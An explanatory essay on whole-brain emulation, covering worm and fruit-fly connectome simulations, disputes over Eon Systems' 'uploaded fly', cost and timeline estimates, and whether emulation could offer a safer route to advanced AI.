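According to a 2025 essay in Asterisk, scientists have tried to simulate the worm for over 25 years with little success. In 2004, a project at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The team knew the wiring but not the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that made the model react correctly. OpenWorm, an open-source project to model the whole animal, began in 2011. Around the same time, David Dalrymple at MIT planned to stimulate neurons in living worms with light, many thousands of times, and learn the missing properties from the responses. Dalrymple wrote in 2011 that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still unsolved in 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012.

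Asterisk reports that OpenWorm has made no substantial progress towards a realistic whole-brain simulation in the past ten years, and attributes this to a lack of data. For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at once. Newer microscopes can record calcium signals from the worm's entire brain, but researchers still have to collect the recordings, probably from thousands of animals.

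Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies the worm, drew a stronger conclusion in MIT Technology Review in 2015. He argued that a map of connections is not sufficient to simulate a nervous system, and that if scientists could upload or even roughly simulate any brain, it should be the worm's. Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who started the Brain Preservation Prize, called the argument "incredibly misleading" in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He said the worm is hard to simulate because biologists know too little about how its neurons and synapses function. The case for uploading assumes that decades of separate experiments will have supplied this knowledge. Seung had made the same point.

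This reply seems right, but it works only as a defense of the wiring-plus-models claim. If the wiring-only claim were true, the map would have been enough, and it wasn't. The wiring-plus-models claim remains untested in the worm because nobody has had the models. Its defenders therefore cannot cite the worm as support, and they can blame any number of failures on missing data unless they say in advance which data would be enough.

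Hendricks agreed in the comments that simulating the worm is possible in principle, but raised learning as a harder case. When worms learn to avoid a taste, a particular form of the insulin receptor moves to a set of synapses. As far as Hendricks knew, nobody had checked whether this changes anything visible in an electron microscope. If the move isn't visible, a trained worm and an untrained one could have identical connectomes, and nobody could use a general model of their neurons to tell them apart.

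### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fly offers a better test, because its connectome comes with predicted signs and researchers can switch chosen types of neuron on or off in living animals. Shiu and colleagues built a model of 127,400 neurons from the adult fly's brain. They treated every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its input, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations describe each neuron:

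dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input from its synapses. Without input, v drifts back to its resting value V_rest, −52 millivolts, at a pace set by T, 20 milliseconds. g fades faster, at a pace set by τ, 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, v returns to −52, and the neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. 1.8 milliseconds after firing, the neuron raises the g of each neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, or lowers it by that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

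Shiu and colleagues took the electrical values from earlier fly research and fitted only the synaptic weight, 0.275 millivolts. Solving the model's equations shows that a single burst of input raises the voltage of a resting neuron by at most about 0.043 millivolts per excitatory synapse, so about 160 synapses have to act together to raise it the 7 millivolts needed to fire. Since connected neurons in the fly's central brain share about five synapses on average, a model neuron usually fires only when many inputs converge on it or a few strong ones fire rapidly.

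No neuron in the model fires spontaneously, so the researchers made selected sensory neurons fire and observed which other neurons followed. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed, always fired. They then shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the same overall distribution, and MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled networks. This is good evidence that the response depends on the fly's particular wiring. It does not show how accurate the wiring has to be, because a complete shuffle is a much bigger change than scanning errors would cause.

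The model also predicted things that the researchers didn't know. Ir94e taste neurons had a suggested role in attracting flies to low salt, but in the model they inhibited MN9. When the researchers activated these neurons in living flies with light, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar. The model also predicted how strongly two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would excite the same grooming neuron. Only the first group, which makes 103 synapses onto it, excited it strongly in the model, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The second group makes 78 synapses onto it, enough to suggest that it should excite the neuron too. It probably doesn't do so strongly because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to the grooming neuron, though nobody had yet tested this in a fly.

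### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91% were correct. Most were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether activating it extends the proboscis.

The largest group of predictions came from a screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make flies extend the proboscis. It predicted that the other 95 would not activate MN9, but four of them also caused extension. That is 95% accuracy, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types had this effect. Finding 10 of those 14 with one false alarm is more impressive than the overall percentage. The model's accuracy on predictions outside the screen was 84%.

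The model's mistakes mostly involved inhibition and neuromodulation. A cell type called Phantom extends the proboscis in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model could not reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, which leaves nothing to inhibit. It also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea in feeding. Disabling a gene in Usnea that flies need to process neuropeptides had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cell. This result supports Marder's objection, and it comes from the circuit where the model performed best.

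The model by Shiu and colleagues did well with less than Seung had asked for, since it used one neuron model for the whole brain instead of one per type. Differences between neuron types may often matter little for short paths from sensation to movement. But the model leaves out hunger, learning and every other internal state, and the researchers do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate. Success in flies also does not transfer easily to mammals. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) points out that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of what the fly brain does, while learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

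### Training the missing values

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of the fly's visual system with 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons. They kept the connections from the connectome and trained the unknown values on a visual task. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the trained network could predict neural activity across the pathways that detect motion.

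Shiu and colleagues report 734 trained values, far fewer than the number of neurons, so cells of the same type have to share them, much as in Seung's parts list. The result is therefore some of the best support for the wiring-plus-models claim, at least in a regular, repetitive part of the brain whose task researchers already know. The method would be harder to apply to a whole brain, because nobody can list every task a fly's brain performs. Training can also find values that make the model perform the task differently from the animal. The theoretical work on network models mentioned earlier suggests that recordings from a small share of the neurons could rule out such solutions.

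### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that now employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, described it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The percentage matches the one from Shiu and colleagues, which measures the accuracy of predictions from a brain model without a body, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

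Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful account of how the fly works. The software exchanges information between the brain model and a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. Contact with food activates taste neurons in the model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The software reads a few output neurons: two for steering, one for forward speed, MN9 for feeding, and several for grooming. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly each output affects movement, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The system also includes Lappalainen's visual model, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

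The wiring therefore helps select a behaviour, such as grooming in response to dust, while the controllers determine how the fly walks. Even the selection is a weak test of the wiring. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each step. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so its criticism is not due to hostility to the goal.

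The obvious check would be to replace the connectome with a random network and rerun the demonstration. Srinivas Turaga, a research group leader at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu did not entirely disagree, and suggested calling the system a digital twin or an embodied model. Going by the earlier shuffling test, a fly with a random brain would probably not start feeding when it tasted sugar, but it might still appear to walk normally.

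Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking can reveal little about a brain model. They connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body, using random connections to send signals from the body's 148 sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left both these connections and the worm's own untrained. Only a separate artificial network learned, by trial and error, to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues argue that random wiring in place of the worm's connectome would have worked equally well, but they do not report trying it.

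### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026, Janelia and Google researchers published a male fly connectome with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, as reported in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain*. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons. Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games.

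For a version of Doom, one developer fed each frame of the game into the model's sensory neurons and used the resulting activity to control movement. When the player took damage, the software stimulated two dopamine-releasing cells as a learning signal. In another project, the model steered Mario into walls, according to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one based on the rhythm game Beat Saber said that the system had overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it made little use of its visual input. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, which trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own connections.

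*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that does include feedback from a body. It simulates 166,700 neurons with the values from Shiu and colleagues, takes input from a webcam, and drives a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine send signals back to the model's senses of balance and leg position. But the leg motor neurons set only the speed of the machine's left and right sides, and its mechanical legs produce the gait.

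### How much of the connectome a behaviour needs

In 2025 Pugliese and colleagues released a simulation in which the wiring does produce a walking rhythm. It represents 4,604 neurons of the male fly's nerve cord, including 144 motor neurons. A steady signal to a single neuron descending from the brain makes the motor neurons oscillate, and no trained controller supplies the rhythm. The team could still get an oscillation after removing all but 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, the motor neurons and three interneurons.

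Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, tested this small circuit with 32 new random draws of the model's unmeasured values. The rhythm survived in all 32, which suggests that it does not depend on one particular set of values. When the researchers removed any one of the three interneurons, the rhythm failed every time. It also failed when they replaced one of the three with its twin of the same type from the other side of the body, so a neuron's type did not determine its role. Unlike the full model, the small circuit reportedly does not change the frequency of its rhythm when the strength of the stimulus changes.

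Mahdavi and colleagues then modelled the entire male nervous system, using a version of the dataset with 176,422 neurons. They stimulated all the sensory neurons, recorded the response of the motor neurons, and searched for neurons they could remove without changing that response. Removing 62,844 carefully chosen neurons had almost no effect (a loss of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1), while removing the same number at random caused an average loss of 0.727.

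At the extreme, the researchers kept only the sensory neurons, the motor neurons and 93 others. The circuit still passed their test with a loss of 0.46, but the test at that point allowed a loss of up to 0.5. They measured loss against the full model, so the results show how much of the simulation is redundant, not that a living fly could manage without the same neurons.

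## What the dispute means for reaching AI by emulating brains

Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that the first machines as capable as humans would be copies of human brains. A system that engineers design from scratch might pursue goals that harm people, whereas a copied person would start with human goals. This case for building emulations first has three premises: that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, that they can do so before other advanced AI arrives or soon enough afterwards to matter, and that the copy keeps the original's values.

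Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that copying a brain requires little understanding of how the whole brain works. They cited the economist Robin Hanson, who took part in their workshop, on the immense economic impact that copyable brains could have. That impact depends on the copies arriving before cheaper software can do the same work.

Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with risks from advanced AI, makes the safety argument most plainly in her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. She says emulations are a relatively known quantity because "they have our values". Her *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI. The description of a talk from a 2023 workshop, reposted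 in the Lifeboat Foundation's *What can AI do for Whole Brain Emulation* (2025), still presents emulated minds as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing the parts of a piece of cortex, and how they respond to signals, from knowing what the arrangement is for. Emulation requires knowing only the parts and the local rules by which they change. If synchronised oscillations matter for thought, for instance, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce them even if its builders don't know why they matter. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) likewise expects emulation to require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

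The fly models give this idea some support, because they predicted responses that the modellers did not know about. But a wiring diagram omits many of the local rules, and researchers have to measure or model each missing quantity. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) hope that AI can estimate these quantities from sparse recordings combined with a dense wiring map of the same tissue. This might supply the numbers without a theory of the brain. Researchers would still have to decide what to record, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation requires some functional understanding.

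Other people could also use that understanding. Bostrom expects that, well before anyone achieves even a crude emulation, the work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI", which borrows elements from the brain without being biologically realistic. He considers this a worse route than designing AI from mathematical principles, because its builders could succeed without knowing what they had built. Salamon points out that three inputs to emulation (computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience) also speed up brain-like AI. In the 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom similarly think that a high-level understanding of the brain could probably be used to produce AI, and that efficient simulations of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might help too.

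In 2012 Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reported on a two-day 2011 workshop about whether to speed up emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, an online discussion of their report, quotes the group's best guess that humanity should not do so. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. One commenter doubted that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation, since having good model neurons is a long way from knowing how to build a mind out of them. Another replied that evolution has already optimised neurons for building intelligence, and that researchers will be able to simulate the simpler parts of the brain before the whole.

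The stronger the objections from Marder and Miller are, the more reason there is to worry about a spillover into AI. If the wiring-only claim were true, emulation would mostly require better scanning, and a faster microscope would give AI developers little insight into learning. If emulation also needs models of how synapses change with experience, neuroscientists must work out the brain's learning rules, which are probably what an AI developer would most like to have.

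So far, though, AI has advanced with little help from this kind of neuroscience. The 2026 essay on emulation and the AI transition reviews the major innovations in deep learning, the method behind current AI, and finds that neuroscience contributed directly to only two: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network of 1989, a design for processing images. The essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, or four days on the highest of its three estimates. These are guesses, and deep learning could still stall until neuroscience supplies a missing idea. But Bostrom's worry now looks less pressing than it did in 2014, mainly because AI developers did not need to wait for neuroscience, which also makes emulation less likely to come first.

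### Time and money

In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They find that mapping the brain's wiring has advanced faster than recording its activity. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of an organism's neurons at once with enough resolution to see single spikes.

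Even in the worm, the best recordings of neural activity capture only about half of the neurons, for a few minutes, in animals that cannot move, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report. For a mouse, sampling 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements every second. Current microscopes can follow about a million neurons 20 times a second, which produces 1/700 as many measurements.

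Lack of data limits brain emulation more than lack of computing power does. Models need recordings and wiring from the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that such datasets are exceptionally rare. Even these datasets often lack the molecular labels needed to determine a model, and passive recordings alone are often not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers need ways to infer what neurons do from structure and molecules, because connectomes of large brains will become feasible long before complete recordings do. The proposed structure-to-dynamics compiler is meant to make this inference.

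Brain mapping is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, that human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, and that the project could take up to 17 years. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool Google released in 2025, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would lower Wellcome's proofreading figure to roughly $90–260 million. That fits his estimate of low hundreds of millions of dollars for a first mouse connectome, although elsewhere in the same essay he describes a route costing $100 million over about five years.

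A connectome is only one ingredient, so Schons gives separate estimates for emulations:

| Emulation | Cost | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | About $100 million | In three to eight years |
| First convincing mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| First human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

The mouse and human figures are optimistic and depend on the smaller emulations succeeding. Schons allows that the work could cost ten times as much and take another ten years for the mouse and another 20 to 50 for humans. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to pool data from many individuals. The Allen Institute in Seattle repeated the three-to-eight-year estimate in May 2026, but one of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so the repetition is not independent support. Newer projects also have to start by collecting data.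 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years gathering, and open questions about the plan's usefulness and feasibility.

AI built by other methods is advancing much faster than brain emulation. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and did a growing share of the leading AI companies' research. A human emulation seems very unlikely to come first unless AI development stops for decades.

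### Whether AI could speed emulation up

Emulation might still matter if it came soon after other advanced AI. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience. Schons expects some steps to speed up greatly but doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole process, because its speed depends in large part on chemistry and tissue handling.

The 2026 essay estimates how long a human brain emulation would take if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrived tomorrow. It gives about six months if everything worked first time, and more realistically over a year. AI could take over the proofreading and design the experiments, but laboratories would still have to grow neurons for one to three months before testing them, try the method on mice, and process a human brain in about 1.2 million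 blocks. Scanning all the blocks in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody has yet built at that scale. The essay puts the cost of such a scan at about $4 billion. Schons multiplies present mouse costs by 1,000 and gets roughly $100 billion for a first human connectome. The $4 billion estimate assumes faster microscopes that can also resolve synapses, and existing ones do not yet do both.

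How long the rest would take depends on the rules by which neurons and synapses change over hours and days. For each measurement, a laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a known chemical setting, preserve it, and read out its molecules. This would cost perhaps $30–100. The essay suggests that a million measurements, for about $100 million in total, might be enough if each neuron type can be studied separately. If the rules depend heavily on context, it might take 100 million measurements or more, at $5–10 billion. In the lobster studies, the effect of one conductance depends on all the others, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously.

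The emulation would also be expensive to use. The essay estimates that it would occupy about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at most about five times faster than a person. That speed limit weakens one of the main arguments for emulation. Salamon imagined a careful project with a four-year lead over its rivals. Its emulated researchers would run 1,000 times faster than people, giving them 4,000 years to work on safety. At five times human speed, they would have 20 years. Other AI systems running on the same chips would probably do far more work.

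The essay's author therefore thinks that emulation could help with the transition to advanced AI only if a moratorium held other AI back. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, an emulation takes T months to build, and earlier investment saves Δ months. For a small Δ, the chance that the time saved makes the difference is roughly:

hΔe^(−hT)

This is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). If T is 12 months and Δ is 0.3 months, the essay's guess for $100 million spent before AGI, the maximum is 0.9%. The essay also gives only a 1% chance to a world in which emulations are useful and countries agree on a moratorium.

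The estimate depends much more on its inputs than on its formula. The figure of 0.3 months, or about nine days, is based on the assumption that later AI would redo most of the early research anyway. If a decade of work on flies and mice showed which molecules a scan has to record, it could save much more time than that, because scanning destroys the brain and nobody can go back to measure a property they missed. Still, the broad conclusion seems right that without a long and deliberate pause, human emulation will probably arrive too late to shape the first advanced AI.

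### Whether a copy would keep its values

Zanichelli and colleagues mention that one motive for work on emulation is to make alignment easier, that is, to make it easier to get AI systems to act in line with human values. Schons started with the same motive but has become less sure of it because AI is developing so quickly. Bostrom thinks a good enough emulation could keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but that a cruder method would first produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

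The evidence on neuromodulators, which help to govern mood and motivation, suggests that these would be distorted most. Zanichelli and colleagues find that current models largely leave neuromodulators out and that researchers can track them only sparsely. A person's moral beliefs may well be stored in synapses along with their other memories, but a copy made from the wiring alone could remember its original's promises and feel no inclination to keep them. The hope that a copy would inherit its original's values therefore depends on neuromodulators, which are what a connectome records least well.

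The 2026 essay makes a similar point about learning. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is fairly robust. But the rules by which a brain changes seem more delicate. For example, antidepressants alter emotional processing, and lack of sleep badly impairs the storage of memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might seem normal at first and then drift, much as a person might after long use of a drug. This would be hard to catch in testing, because a fly model's failure to respond to sugar is obvious at once, but a copied person could do well in an interview on the first day and change over the following months.

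An emulation has to stay within the range of states that human brains can be in, though it does not have to reproduce one exact mood. Outside that range, experience with people would be a poor guide to what the emulation might do.

Defenders can reply that even an imperfect copy would be easier to understand or trust than an unfamiliar kind of AI. Salamon suggests using what psychologists know to choose whom to copy, and designing institutions in advance that give the copies good incentives. These measures work only if the copies are faithful enough for human psychology to apply to them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes borrowing some of the brain's architecture, or training AI systems on brain data, neither of which requires a complete copy. Humans cope well with unfamiliar conditions, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate, and the paper attributes these traits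 to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms.

This comes close to the neuromorphic AI that Bostrom warned about. A system with circuits like those of the human cortex might learn as people do without caring about anyone, if it lacked the chemistry behind social motives. Engineers could read every variable in an emulation, but the brain would still be hard to understand. Salamon compares its organisation to "spaghetti code" and warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. The 2026 essay argues that developers can already see more of what happens inside a language model than they could inside a person.

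### If the connectome needs general models

If the wiring-plus-models claim is true and the wiring-only claim is false, engineers could still copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, but they would first need good models of how each type of neuron and synapse responds to modulators and changes with experience. According to the 2026 essay, the field would largely build these models once, rather than again for each brain. The first human emulation would come late and be expensive, but each one after that would mainly require a scan of the new person.

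That would leave emulation with a smaller role in AI safety than Salamon hoped. Copies of particular people might help with slow decisions about the long-term future, after other AI had arrived or while governments were holding it back. Their values would probably be among the last things emulation got right, because the models would have to stay accurate over months of learning in one individual. Emulated flies and mice could be useful much sooner, for testing drugs and theories of the brain, and those uses would not require trusting the animals' judgement.

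If general models also fail because neurons of the same type differ too much between people, each emulation would need a molecular scan as well as a connectome. Technicians can currently label about four to six kinds of molecule in one imaging pass, and each further pass would add to the cost of copying a person.
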